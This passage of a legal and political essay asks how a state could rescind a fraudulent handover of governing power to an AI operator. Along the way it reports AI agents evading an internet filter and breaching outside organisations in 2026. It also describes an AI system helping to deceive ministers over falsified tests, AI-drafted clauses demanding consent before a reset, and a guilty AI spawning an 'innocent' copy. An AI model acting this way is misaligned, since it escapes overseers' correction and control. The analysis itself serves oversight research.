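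So the private owners kept their titles even though the defence designed for people like them had failed, but they may not feel very secure. Carpay, in *BC should repeal DRIPA and protect homeowners' property titles*, writes that fifteen months after the ruling nobody had recorded a sale in the area, and that appraisers put commercial values 40 to 70 per cent lower. Carpay runs an advocacy group, opposes the judgment and does not identify the appraisers, so the figures need checking. But a buyer would have reason to wait until the courts had settled who owned what.

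Other courts have given current owners more protection. In 2000, Ontario's Court of Appeal found that a nineteenth-century sale of reserve land was invalid but used the good-faith purchaser rule to uphold the current owners' titles (summarised in the Centre for First Nations Governance's *Chippewas of Sarnia Band v. Canada (Attorney General)*). The US Supreme Court also gave great weight to settled expectations in *City of Sherrill* (2005), though that dispute concerned sovereignty.

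The *Cowichan* ruling may not last. The federal government, the province and Richmond are appealing, and Castanet reports that the Cowichan are also pursuing an appeal while negotiating with the province. According to Carpay, the main arguments are due in November 2027. In New Brunswick, an appeal court refused in December 2025 to declare Aboriginal title over private land, and in May 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear a challenge to that ruling. The CityNews headline *Aboriginal title can’t apply to private land, Supreme Court of Canada decides* (2026) overstates the Supreme Court's decision, because refusing to hear an appeal does not settle the legal question for the rest of the country.

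Montrose Properties, the largest private landowner in the area, asked Young's court to reopen a trial that had lasted more than 500 days. A judge refused in June 2026 and called the attempt an abuse of process, as paNOW's *B.C. landowner loses bid to reopen landmark Cowichan Aboriginal title case* (2026) reports. According to the law firm Blakes, Montrose had known about the claim since at least 2016 but did not try to take part until after the judgment. Outsiders who wait can therefore lose their chance to be heard, just as victims who wait can lose the right to rescind.

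### Which of the 400,000 are protected?

If the agreement was voidable, the invented state is in a better position than British Columbia, because the operator had real authority until year 5. The operator's decisions were valid when it made them, just as Norris owned the Jaguar before Caldwell rescinded. If the agreement was void, the holders would be closer to the position of the Richmond landowners, because the operator would have had no power to issue their documents.

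Suppose the 400,000 people in the invented case fall into these groups:

| What they hold | People | What they gave for it | What the state could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land titles | 50,000 | Usually the market price | Leave the titles in place |
| Permits | 250,000 | A small fee | Honour them until they expire, then apply its own rules |
| Pensions | 100,000 | Often nothing to the operator | Keep paying, and correct errors for the future |

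The good-faith purchaser rule clearly fits only the first group. Someone who received a pension without paying for it is not a purchaser, even if she acted in good faith. If the state demanded back money she had already spent, she might raise the defence of change of position, but the defence would not entitle her to next month's payment.

Notice is also a poor test for public services, because treating knowledge of the fraud as bad faith would punish people who have no alternative. A buyer who hears rumours about a Jaguar can look for another car, but someone who needs a pension has to apply to whoever runs the pension system, even if she has read about the fraud in the newspaper.

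Timing still matters, because more people acquire rights while the state delays. If the system granted 80,000 of these rights each year, 240,000 people acquired theirs before the state discovered the fraud in year 3, and another 160,000 before it gave notice in year 5. Caldwell went to the police the day he learned of the fraud, whereas this state let the operator keep creating rights for two years and could hardly blame the people who received them.

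None of these people needs the operator to stay in charge. A landowner needs her title to remain valid, but it makes no difference to her who decides the next application. The state can therefore take back its authority without disturbing existing rights, much as Caldwell could have rescinded against Norris while an innocent buyer kept the car.

Suppose banks had lent the operator money on the strength of the 400 million or so it receives in fees each year. If the state rescinds, that income disappears and the operator may fail. Even so, the banks should not be treated like Overend's creditors. Oakes had become a member of the company, and the law made members contribute to its debts, whereas the state only bought a service. A lender who takes over the right to receive payments under a contract also normally takes the risk that the contract is defective.

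The operator's insolvency could still cost the state money, because the state's claim for a net refund of 0.5 billion would ordinarily rank equally with those of other unsecured creditors. If unsecured creditors received 20 per cent of what they were owed, the state would get 0.1 billion.

### A law validating past decisions

Legislation would be the safest way to protect the 400,000. Parliament could provide that decisions the system made before the date of rescission have the same effect as if an authorised official had made them.

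Canada's Supreme Court faced a more extreme version of this problem in 1985. Manitoba had been passing laws in English alone since 1890, although its constitution required French as well. In *Reference re Manitoba Language Rights* the judges held that all those laws were invalid. To prevent chaos, they treated the current ones as temporarily valid while the province translated them. They also preserved rights that people had already acquired, partly under the de facto officer doctrine, which lets the public rely on the acts of an official whose appointment later proves defective.

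The practical case for validation is strong when a state has few officials. If each of the 200 who remain could review 500 decisions a year, reviewing all 400,000 would take them four years and leave no time for other work. If the state validated the decisions first and then had the same staff check a random 5 per cent, they could finish in about ten weeks.

But a law that validated every past decision would defeat much of the purpose of rescinding. Apart from any money returned, the state would have done little more than terminate the agreement. The law would also confirm the system's mistakes, including decisions that wrongly refused people a benefit.

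A better law would protect grants but let people reopen refusals. It would not protect anything the operator awarded to itself or its affiliates, or anything a recipient obtained by lying. Parliament would also need to keep its power to change the rules for the future. Otherwise, an operator that expected to be caught could hand out fifty-year permits and leave the returning government very little to decide.

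Someone has to pay when the state honours grants that were wrongly made. Suppose the check finds that 2,000 of the 100,000 pensions should never have been awarded. At 5,000 a year each, honouring them would cost 10 million a year, which the state could try to recover from the operator as a loss caused by the fraud. The New Brunswick judgment, as Carpay describes it, follows similar reasoning, since the Crown would have to compensate Indigenous claimants while the private owners' titles would be unaffected. If the operator is insolvent, though, taxpayers will bear the cost of the pensions.

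### Could an AI system be an innocent outsider?

*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) proposes giving AI systems rights that the state would also have to consider. Deleting an AI that qualified for protection would be a crime. The AI would own its weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves) and the computing resources it needs to exist. It could not lose these property rights, even by agreement. Sekatskaya argues that an AI with a secure existence would have less reason to seize power. She leaves open which systems would qualify and how to count one that can be copied.

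Companies currently own their AI systems, so the operator's system has no property of its own that rescission could disturb. If the invented state had adopted Sekatskaya's proposal before year 0, it could still end the decision handover and stop the system from running taxes and benefits without violating either of the proposed rights, because neither includes a right to govern. Similarly, a minister who loses office keeps her life and her house.

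The trust handover would be harder to end. A dismissed system would keep its computers and everything it had learned about the electricity grid. The state could disconnect it from the power stations, but people would still be relying on it not to find another way in. Storing an inactive copy would be safer and would avoid deleting the system, but Sekatskaya also objects to developers interrupting or overwriting an AI without its consent. A right to keep running would therefore interfere with rescission far more than a right not to be deleted. However, she expects societies to extend these rights gradually, as humans and AIs show that they can be trusted, so a system that had helped to deceive ministers would have a weak claim to early protection.

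Software also allows a form of restoration that is impossible for people. If the state had a saved copy of the system from year 0, it could roll the system back to that version and erase what it had learned since. This would be an unusually literal *restitutio in integrum*, but it would not solve much, because the operator falsified the test results for the year 0 version.

Some AI-drafted rules would require an AI system's consent before it is changed or reset. For *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had language models write constitutions for an imagined community of AI agents. In each of 40 sessions, one model played six or seven characters, who debated and voted on the text. Thirty-five of the constitutions required an agent's consent to various changes to that agent. Eleven had clauses on rollback, several of which gave agents a right to return to an earlier state.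 One clause banned forced resets without consent, except as a "necessary, proportionate, and audited last resort".

These drafts are not evidence that AI systems want such rights, because the researchers asked for a constitution and cast one character as a digital rights expert. That character supplied 36 per cent of the clauses they could trace, probably because it always spoke first. It is more revealing that none of the 627 clauses addressed whether earlier consent would still bind an agent that had been rolled back or copied, and so might be a different entity. Ricaud and Galushko point out that consent normally assumes that the person who agrees will still exist afterwards.

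Suppose the invented system agreed in year 0 that the state could roll it back if the agreement ended. In year 5 it objects that it has changed too much to be the same system that agreed. The state can rightly reply that a different system would not be the one that received authority over taxes in year 0 either, and cannot inherit that authority while rejecting its conditions.

A separate successor system might have a better case. Suppose in year 4 an unconnected company's AI, which can legally own property, pays the market price for one of the operator's data centres and knows nothing of the fraud. On ordinary principles it is a good-faith purchaser and keeps the data centre, so the state should claim the value from the operator. An AI that took part in the deception could not use this defence, but it could still ask for an allowance for its work, since even a fraudster can receive one.

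Copying makes it easy to abuse the distinction between a guilty system and an innocent outsider. A guilty system could create a successor with no memory of the fraud, transfer its computers to it and present it as innocent. Existing law deals with part of this. A successor that paid nothing is not a purchaser, so its ignorance would not protect it. Someone who buys from an honest owner is normally protected, but courts make an exception for the original wrongdoer, so the guilty system would not gain protection by selling the computers to an honest buyer and buying them back. Courts would need to extend that exception to copies and decide how much a successor can differ from the guilty system before it counts as a separate party.

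Even a clearly innocent successor would have bought only machines. Its good faith could entitle it to keep them, or to compensation if the state needed them to run the grid, but would not give it a right to continue assessing people's taxes.

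## Who could rescind, and who could enforce it?

The 400,000 people who hold permits, titles and pensions need not stop the invented state from rescinding. But somebody has to tell the operator that the agreement is over and make it comply if it ignores them. In year 5 the state still has ministers and judges who could try to do this, but after a more complete handover it might have neither.

### When a letter is enough

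In 2005 HMRC, the UK tax authority, signed a settlement with the General Electric (GE) group about the tax treatment of an investment in Australia. From 2011 HMRC gathered information that, in its view, contradicted what GE had told it. In October 2018 it wrote to GE rescinding the settlement, and a week later it sued. According to the Court of Appeal's *HMRC v IGE USA judgment* (2021), HMRC argued that the judge could declare that the letter had rescinded the settlement at common law, declare that it had done so in equity, or make an order rescinding the settlement in equity.

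HMRC covered every possibility because English law doesn't clearly settle whether a letter is enough to rescind a contract. A letter is enough for a victim of fraud at common law, and both sides accepted that no statutory time limit applies there. But common law rescission requires the parties to return exactly what they received, and GE claimed to have "cast-iron defences", mainly on that ground. One Essex Court's *Court of Appeal rules on limitation period for equitable rescission* explains that the judges applied the six-year limit for damages claims in deceit, by analogy, to HMRC's claim in equity. *Rescinding Contracts for Fraud*, by Tilley and Marenbon, who had acted for HMRC, reports that the Supreme Court agreed to hear an appeal but the parties settled first.

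In the same case the judges described the authorities on equitable rescission as "in a state of disarray", a phrase quoted in Fountain Court's *Book Review* (2023). The reviewer, barrister Charles Béar, explains that if nothing changes until judgment, the other side could sell the disputed property during the case. The textbook he reviews suggests a compromise for fraud, in which the victim's notice would rescind the contract in a weak sense until the court makes its order. Ho (2026), in *The Proprietary Consequences of Rescission in Equity*, argues that in fraud cases rescission in equity should take effect when the victim chooses it.

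*Rescission as a Self-Help Remedy* (2000) takes the opposite view and calls for an end to rescission without a court. It argues that the main difficulty arises once the parties have partly performed the contract, because someone then has to work out who owes what and whether outsiders' titles are secure. That is a good objection to relying on a letter alone, but not to letting the letter fix the date of rescission, since a judge can do the accounts later and a fraudster should not gain from a slow court.

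In practice, a party that rescinds can often avoid court only if the other side cooperates. The Canadian text *Rescission and Restitution* notes that nobody needs to sue if both sides give everything back voluntarily. Otherwise, someone must ask a court for an order. The buyers of a £32.5 million London house did this, saying that the seller had concealed a serious moth infestation (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Patarkatsishvili and another v Woodward Fisher press summary*, 2025).

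The invented state should do as HMRC did: send a letter, then ask a court for a declaration or, failing that, an order. It can't rely on the common law alone, because it can't return five years of services it has already used. If the six-year limit runs from when the state discovered the fraud in year 3, it has until year 9 to sue.

Notice of rescission must also reach the right party. In Caldwell's dispute over the Jaguar, the Court of Appeal said that a private note or a remark to a third party does not normally count as notice, but retaking the property does, even without a letter. On that reasoning, the state might rescind by sending engineers to take over the grid's control room, though that would be dangerous. Caldwell did not have to notify the swindler or retake the car, because the swindler had deliberately disappeared. A court might extend this exception to an AI system that kept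 running after the company behind it had vanished, and accept a public announcement instead.

### Who signs for a state?

According to Bant, rescission differs from an ordinary claim for repayment because it depends on the wronged party's choice. A state with an excellent case can therefore remain bound because nobody with authority has chosen to rescind.

Closing the ministry that signed an agreement does not usually cause this problem. When governments merge or rename departments, the legislation normally transfers the departments' rights to a successor. Outsiders can also rely on the authority that usually goes with an office. In the Ukrainian bond case, the UK Supreme Court held that the finance minister had apparent authority to bind the country, even though Ukraine said he had broken its borrowing rules.

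The case is harder when two people claim the same office. Rival boards of Venezuela's central bank gave the Bank of England conflicting instructions about gold worth nearly $2 billion. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that English judges must accept the British government's recognition of Juan Guaidó as interim president, although Nicolás Maduro ran the country. If the invented state split in this way, a minister in exile might be able to give valid notice abroad without controlling any power stations at home.

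The wrongdoer may also control the claimant. The company that bought Sombrero island sued only after its shareholders had replaced the first directors, whom d'Erlanger's group had chosen. English company law now also lets a shareholder ask a judge for permission to bring the company's claim against a director who has wronged it. Citizens have no such general power over a state's contracts. They can ask a court to review whether ministers acted lawfully, but they can't rescind a contract on the ministers' behalf.

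Suppose the invented state had also handed its legal department to the operator. A minister would still have the right to send the notice, but the operator's system would advise her on whether to send it and draft it if she decided to. She should use an outside lawyer, and would need to realise that before asking the system.

### Nobody speaks for humanity

Humanity as a whole has no office that could rescind a transfer of power to AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Whoever is in control must be able to change those goals. They also need a working cycle of observing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and subordinate parts that don't work against them.

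Humanity has "no defined locus of authority", as Chin and colleagues put it. Its goals emerge from billions of people and many institutions. Even so, it has sometimes acted almost as a single group. Scientists found that industrial chemicals were thinning the ozone layer, governments agreed to ban them, and the layer began to recover. The United Nations has also adopted development goals on behalf of the world.

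Governments could use the same machinery to withdraw authority from AI systems by treaty. The treaty would bind only the states that joined, and, unlike in the ozone negotiations, the negotiators might rely on briefings written by the systems they were trying to restrict. Chin and colleagues suggest that slowness can be an advantage when humanity sets its goals, because it leaves time for second thoughts. Slowness does more harm in a rescission, because the people who could take over from the AI systems keep leaving during the delay.

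But if nobody can rescind a handover on humanity's behalf, nobody could have agreed to it or affirmed it on humanity's behalf either. Each government or company gave up only its own authority, and each could try to take it back. Rescinding separately works fairly well for decision handovers, because one country can return decisions about welfare benefits to its own officials while its neighbours leave theirs to AI.

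After a trust handover, a country that disconnects its own AI systems may still depend on the restraint of systems in other countries. Many of the separate handovers may also involve systems from the same few suppliers. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that by late 2025 three companies supplied 88 per cent of the market for business access to language models through APIs.

People could choose in advance which group AI systems must answer to. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* discusses "full deference", in which people rely on AI for everything and could not stop it if it were hostile. The author wants such systems to remain "corrigible", which means they would still accept correction from some group of people or a structure that people ultimately run. That would give someone the standing to order a halt. But the author's example is part of the US government, and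 most people in the world cannot vote in US elections.

### How the law revives a missing claimant

Company law can bring back a claimant that has ceased to exist. When a British company is dissolved, its remaining property and rights normally pass to the Crown as *bona vacantia*, or ownerless property. If someone then discovers that the company was defrauded, its former directors can't simply sue in its name.

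The Companies Act 2006 offers two ways to restore the company to the register. If the registrar struck it off because it seemed defunct, a former director or shareholder can apply to the registrar. A wider group, including creditors, can apply to a court. Either way, applicants normally have six years from the dissolution, but there is no limit for someone who wants to sue the company for personal injury.

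A dissolved company that is restored counts as having existed all along. In *Peaktone v Joddrell* (2012), the Court of Appeal held that restoring a company validated a claim brought against it while it was dissolved. Restoration might also validate a notice of rescission sent in the company's name while it was dissolved.

Restoring a company does not undo sales the Crown made in the meantime. If the Crown sold the company's warehouse for £300,000 and it is now worth £500,000, the buyer keeps the warehouse and the company receives the £300,000, less the Crown's reasonable costs. The buyer is better protected than someone who buys from a fraudster, because he does not have to show good faith.

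If a similar rule applied to the invented state, and its last offices had closed in year 5, someone could apply to restore it until year 11. Restoration would bring back its legal identity, its claim against the operator and the proceeds of any buildings sold, but not its experienced staff. But companies can be restored only because a registrar and a court still exist after they are dissolved. A state has no equivalent register, and its restoration depends largely on its own people and on other governments.

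### Acting for someone who cannot decide

People can also lose the ability to make a decision. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 covers adults who cannot understand, remember or weigh the relevant information, or communicate a choice, because of an impairment of the mind or brain. A person can appoint an attorney in advance to act for her if this happens. If she has not, the Court of Protection can make the decision or appoint a deputy. In a lawsuit, a litigation friend acts for her and must have no interest opposed to hers.

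Joanne Dunhill suffered a brain injury when a motorcycle hit her in 1999. Four years later she settled her claim for £12,500, a small fraction of its value. A litigation friend challenged the settlement, and in *Dunhill v Burgin* (2014) the Supreme Court held that it did not bind her because she had lacked capacity when she agreed to it and no judge had approved it. The Court assessed her capacity to handle the claim she really had, which was much more complicated than the one her lawyers had presented.

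A parliament that relies on AI briefings could have a similar problem. Its members may understand the simple choice a briefing presents ("renew the contract or lose the service") but not the actual decision, because the briefing may leave out other options.

Taking the comparison much further would be dangerous. The Act presumes that adults have capacity, and an unwise choice does not prove that they lack it. Someone who declares that a whole population can't decide for itself, and offers to decide for it, is usually seeking power over it. The power of attorney is the safest part of the law to borrow, because people choose their attorney while they still have capacity.

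### Judges who use the same systems

If the operator ignores the notice, the invented state must go to court, where the judge may rely on AI too. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) reports that a Brazilian municipal government used AI to draft legislation in 2023, and that some US federal judges have used it to research cases and draft opinions. He expects AI agents to produce and enforce more law as they improve.

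One risk is that the tools all make the same mistakes. If the same underlying model helps draft a statute and then helps a judge interpret it, a bias in the model affects both, and the judge's reading seems to confirm the drafter's. Another risk is that AI systems may shape the rules that govern them. Kolt gives the example of the document Anthropic uses to guide its Claude models, which lists several Claude models among its authors. In the invented state, the operator's system might help draft a procurement law that made contracts like the operator's harder to set aside.

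English law has an old rule against judging one's own case. In *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords set aside a Lord Chancellor's decision in favour of a canal company because he owned shares in it, although nobody suggested that the shares had influenced him. A judge who used the operator's software to summarise the evidence against the operator would raise much the same concern. Switching to another supplier's software might not solve the problem if it were built on the same model.

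Businesses have influenced legislation for centuries, though, and judges still rule against them. The people in all of these examples also chose to use AI and could stop. One lawsuit is far less work than running a tax system, and a judge with a few capable clerks could decide the state's claim without AI. The judge and clerks would have more trouble with the evidence, because the operator's system holds most of the records.

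Winning in court may not be enough to recover the property. Caldwell obtained judgment against the dealers for his Jaguar, but when he tried to enforce it, the finance company claimed the car as its own. The Court of Appeal ended that dispute in December 1963, almost four years after the fraud.

A court can fine a company that disobeys an order, seize its assets and send its directors to prison. These penalties should work against the invented operator as long as people run it and have something to lose. Kolt doubts that similar threats would deter AI agents, whose motives may be quite unlike ours, and warns that people may become unable to disable agents more capable than themselves. Police could force their way into the grid's control room but could not run the grid.

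A corrigible system of the kind Redwood Research describes would step aside when told to, so nobody would need to force it. A state that could be confident of this would have much less to worry about. But if the invented state's confidence was based on the falsified test results, it no longer has a reason to expect the system to give up control.

### What the 2026 pauses prove

In 2026 two large AI developers stopped some of their own work. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later imposed a two-week pause on training aimed at deployment. Its *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes how it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations after its models breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August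 2026) reports that it also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI went further in September, when it stopped a training run and announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in that run had got round an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government sites, and reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

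These pauses are good evidence that people at both companies could still halt their systems and were willing to delay valuable products to do so. They count against any claim that a general handover of trust was already complete.

These cases are weaker evidence about whether anyone could halt AI systems after a completed trust handover. The companies stopped work on computers they controlled, and much of it was training and testing that no pensioner or hospital relied on. They stopped voluntarily, so the cases didn't test whether a court could have forced them to. They also had to notice a problem first, and OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack of 11 to 13 July.

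A successful pause shows that a system stopped, but not what would have happened if it had been able to prevent the pause and had tried.

### A right, a body and the power

To take back control lawfully, people need a legal right to do so, a person or body able to exercise that right, and the power to enforce the decision. They can have any one of these without the others.

| Case | Legal right | Someone able to use it | Power to make it effective |
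|---|---|---|---|
| Caldwell on the day he went to the police | Yes | Yes | Not until someone found the car |
| A defrauded company after dissolution | Yes, but it passes to the Crown | Not the company, until someone restores it | Limited by what the Crown has sold |
| OpenAI in September 2026 | Yes, over its own systems | Yes | Yes, for the work it paused |
| The invented state in year 5 | Doubtful after the extension | Yes, its ministers | Partial for taxes and benefits, very little for the grid |
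| Humanity after a completed trust handover | No settled law | No single body | Only if the systems allow it |

Each gap needs a different remedy. A court ruling can settle whether the invented state has the right to rescind, and a law can name the official who gives notice, but neither will supply engineers who can run the grid.

People can also have the power to rescind without the right to do so. Engineers who seized the control room without authority from ministers might remove the operator within an hour. The population would then depend on the engineers' restraint rather than the operator's, and might find the engineers harder to sue.

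## Is a transfer of governing power voidable, void or revocable?

The invented state's right to rescind is doubtful mainly because it extended the agreement in year 4, after discovering the fraud. But an extension can affirm only a voidable agreement, such as Kruger's purchase of the fruit shop. If the state's agreement was void, extending it did not affirm it. If the state only delegated its authority to the operator, it may be able to withdraw that authority without proving fraud.

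### One agreement, three classifications

A homeowner who appoints an estate agent can normally dismiss him whenever she likes. She may owe him damages if she promised him six months' work, but he still loses his authority to sell her house. She doesn't have to show that he deceived her, and it makes no difference how long she was happy with him. English law makes an exception where the authority protects an interest of the agent's own. For example, a borrower who authorises a lender to sell his land on default cannot withdraw that authority while he still owes the money. An AI operator might try to use this exception by lending the state money and taking control of its tax system as security.

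An agreement may be void if the officials who signed it had no power to make it. In *Ayr Harbour Trustees v Oswald* (1883), Scottish harbour trustees wanted to reduce the compensation they owed a man for taking his land by promising never to cut him off from the harbour. The House of Lords held that they could not bargain away powers that Parliament had given them for the public good. In 1991 the Lords held that English councils had no power to make interest rate swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange payments based on different interest rates. The swaps were void, so nobody had to rescind them, but banks and councils still spent years in court recovering what they had paid.

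| If the handover is | What the state must show | Effect of the year 4 extension | Effect of waiting | Decisions already made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voidable | A wrong, such as fraud | Probably ends the right to rescind | Can also end it | Normally valid if made before rescission |
| Void | That no authority ever passed | Cannot affirm the old agreement | None | Invalid unless another rule saves them |
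| A revocable delegation | Only that it has decided to withdraw | None on the power to withdraw, though it may increase damages | None | Normally valid |

Calling the agreement void would free the operator from any duty to keep the grid running, and the 400,000 holders of permits, titles and pensions would need a law validating those rights.

It makes more sense to classify the contract and the authority separately. The contract, which covers fees and services, is voidable for fraud. The power to assess taxes comes from public law, and in English constitutional theory no parliament can bind its successors. A later parliament could therefore repeal the act that gave the operator its authority, whatever ministers had promised. On this view, the state may have lost its right to rescind the contract through the extension, but it can still take back the tax system.

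Withdrawing from the extension might be expensive. Suppose it ran to year 10 and the operator expected a profit of 50 million a year. If the state withdrew in year 5, it would risk a claim for about 250 million, though it could set off its own claim for 500 million in damages for fraud. A country whose constitution protected the operator's role would first have to amend the constitution. Whether the transfer is void, voidable or revocable, the state still has only 200 officials to do the work.

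### What a state can lose by acquiescing

Treaty law contains all three classifications and shows how much depends on which one applies. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, in force since 1980, covers only written agreements between states, not contracts with companies, so this section assumes for now that a neighbouring country supplied the invented state's AI system under a treaty.

If the neighbour obtained the treaty by fraud, the state could invoke the fraud to invalidate it. The convention has similar rules for essential mistakes of fact and for bribed negotiators. But under Article 45 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980), a state loses these rights if, once it knows the facts, it expressly agrees that the treaty remains in force or behaves in a way that amounts to accepting it. The year 4 extension would almost certainly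 be enough. Ministers could not easily plead, as Peyman did, that they did not know their rights, because Article 45 mentions only knowledge of the facts.

The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), the work of a UN body of legal experts, give the reasons for this rule. Without the rule, a state could carry on with a treaty as if nothing had happened, then complain much later because it wanted to get out of it for other reasons.

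Article 45 does not apply to coercion. Under Article 51, a negotiator's signature has no legal effect if someone obtained it by threatening him personally. Under Article 52, a treaty is void if one side obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the UN Charter. The International Law Commission thought that acquiescence should not count against the victim in either case, because the victim may not have been free to object. A text published by AALCO, an intergovernmental legal body for Asia and Africa, similarly argues against letting later conduct make the treaty valid, because that would reward illegal force.

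The drafters disagreed about whether a victim state should be able to approve the treaty after the coercion ended. According to the commentary *Article 51 Coercion of a Representative of a State*, two successive members in charge of the draft wanted to allow this when a negotiator had been threatened, but the Commission decided by nine votes to five that such a treaty should be void. At the conference that adopted the convention, Australia proposed that a state should lose its right to object twelve months after discovering the coercion, but the proposal lost by 56 votes to 17.

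A state that comes to like the terms of a void treaty can still keep them by making a fresh treaty, as the Commission member Yasseen pointed out. This resembles affirmation, but requiring a fresh treaty protects a victim that has stayed silent. Years of silence can leave a state unable to challenge a voidable treaty, but if the treaty is void, the other side has to obtain new consent, which the state is free to refuse.

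It is less obvious why victims of fraud should get weaker protection. In the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 826th meeting* (1966), a speaker contrasted the trickery of fraud with coercion, which was "an open, outright threat". The distinction makes sense if a victim can act freely once it discovers the fraud. But the invented state discovered the operator's lie while the operator was running its power grid. The Commission explained that acquiescence should not count against a state that could not exercise its right freely, which might help here, but the final wording of Article 45 does not include that condition.

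It also matters who committed the wrong. Fraud under Article 49 must come from another negotiating state, so a company's lies would not count unless they were attributable to its government. According to the commentary, threats under Article 51 can come from anyone. A company that blackmailed a minister into signing could therefore make the treaty void, even if the neighbouring government knew nothing about it.

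Some members of the Commission wanted the rule on coercion to cover economic pressure, such as a threat to strangle a country's economy, but the Commission limited the rule to force and left its exact scope to later practice. A hint about withdrawing services would probably fall outside it, though a threat to black out the whole country might not.

### Restoring what can be restored, or simply leaving

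The convention is more generous than English law about restoration. Once a state has established that a treaty is invalid, Article 69 lets each party ask the other to restore the old position "as far as possible". The state doesn't first have to prove that full restoration is possible. This resembles Tamblyn's proposal to cancel first and settle the accounts afterwards. The guilty party cannot demand restoration under this rule, whereas Lord Wright insisted that even a fraudster should get back what he had handed over.

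A state may not need any of these arguments if the treaty lets it withdraw. It can then leave without alleging wrongdoing, and the Commission considered it clear that acquiescence does not affect that right. If the treaty says nothing about leaving, Article 56 allows withdrawal only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and normally requires twelve months' notice. A withdrawal clause could therefore have helped the invented state more than its case on fraud. However, withdrawal would end its obligations only for the future, so it would still need a separate claim to recover its money.

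Some lawyers objected to the rule that a treaty imposed by force is void, because a country strong enough to impose a treaty could also enforce it, even if it was legally void. The Commission replied that the United Nations provided a framework for making the rule effective. That reply depends on someone outside the treaty being strong enough to help, and there might be no one in that position after a complete trust handover to AI.

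### Can a people give up the power to change its mind?

Lawyers can say what follows from each classification, but whether people should be able to transfer power permanently is a question of political philosophy. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that they should. Without a common ruler, he thought, people would live in a war of all against all. To escape it, each person agrees with every other to authorise one ruler or assembly to act for them all. The ruler makes no promise to them, so he cannot break one. Since the subjects have each authorised everything the ruler does, none of them can accuse him of wronging them.

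Hobbes also had a practical argument against letting subjects remove a ruler who broke his conditions. Someone would have to decide whether he had broken them, and because there is no judge above both sides, they would be back at war. Hobbes even thought promises made out of fear could be binding, including a people's submission to a conqueror, which is the opposite of the rule in Article 52.

Most of Hobbes's argument does not fit the invented state. The state had working institutions in year 0, so it did not need an absolute ruler to escape from war. The operator signed a contract with the state and can break it, and judges exist to decide whether it has. The argument becomes more relevant as those institutions disappear, because removing the operator in year 5 could leave people without electricity or pensions. But Hobbes held that subjects owe obedience only while the ruler can protect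 them. His argument therefore gives people a reason to obey a system that keeps them safe, but no reason to make it impossible to remove if it stops doing so.

John Locke, in the second of his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), wrote that rulers hold governing power on trust for the people. If rulers use it against the purposes for which they received it, the people may take it back, and the people judge whether this has happened. Locke also held that a legislature cannot pass its lawmaking power to anyone else, because the people authorised it "to make laws, and not to make legislators". On this view, a parliament that let an AI system write binding laws by itself would have transferred no power to it. Letting the system apply tax rates that parliament had set would be easier to defend.

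Locke thought that power stays with a government for as long as the government lasts, unless the people set a time limit or the rulers forfeit it by misconduct. He is sometimes read as saying that people can dismiss their government whenever they like, but his view is closer to terminating a contract for breach than to dismissing an estate agent. Still, he did not expect people to wait until every safeguard had gone. He wrote that telling them they may set up a new legislature after losing the old one offers relief "when it is too late, and the evil is past cure".

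In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a contract in which an individual sells himself into slavery should be void, because "it is not freedom to be allowed to alienate his freedom". We normally respect people's choices about their own lives because we value their freedom to choose. Someone who sells himself gives up all future use of that freedom, so the reason for respecting his choice no longer applies.

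Mill's argument does not make the invented agreement void, because handing over tax assessments is far from slavery. The argument is much stronger against a clause that would prevent anyone from ever taking back any governing power. It may be even stronger for a country than for one person, because a majority that votes for a permanent transfer also gives away the freedom of those who voted against it.

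People sometimes protect their freedom by limiting their later choices. A country may give its central bank independence so that ministers can't print money before an election, and a constitution may require two-thirds of parliament to approve an amendment. These arrangements make it harder to change course in a hurry, but they still allow change. A delegation of power to AI could work the same way, with a slow procedure for taking the power back rather than a ban on doing so.

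### People who were not there

Anyone who was a child in year 0 had no vote on the handover. Locke held that a father's promises cannot bind his children. Thomas Jefferson took the idea further in a 1789 letter to James Madison. He calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that period.

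Madison replied that regular expiry would unsettle property and create dangerous gaps between governments, and that the living benefit from many things for which earlier generations went into debt. He was surely right that we can't treat an arrangement as void just because the people now subject to it never agreed to it, since hardly any institution would pass that test. But later generations can reasonably expect to inherit a way to change the arrangement, and an irrevocable handover would deny them one.

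Locke thought that using a country's roads could amount to tacit consent to its laws, and one might argue similarly that people accept the arrangement by continuing to live under it. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), David Hume compared this kind of argument to saying that a man accepts a captain's authority by staying aboard, although he was carried onto the ship asleep and would drown if he left. Citizens now have some choice because they can emigrate, but they would lose it if every country handed power to similar AI systems.

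### Does reliance require permanence?

The most practical argument for finality is that other people need to plan. An operator will not build data centres if a new minister can cancel its contract on a whim, and hospitals need to know who will run the grid next winter. Governments can also misuse a right to withdraw. The International Law Commission noted that most states that had challenged treaties on constitutional grounds wanted to escape them for other reasons.

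These are good reasons for notice periods and compensation, but a hospital, like the landowners and pensioners, doesn't need the same operator for ever. Mill similarly thought people should be able to withdraw from most personal commitments, except those about money, but might owe something to anyone who had planned a life around their promises.

### A system with reason to resist

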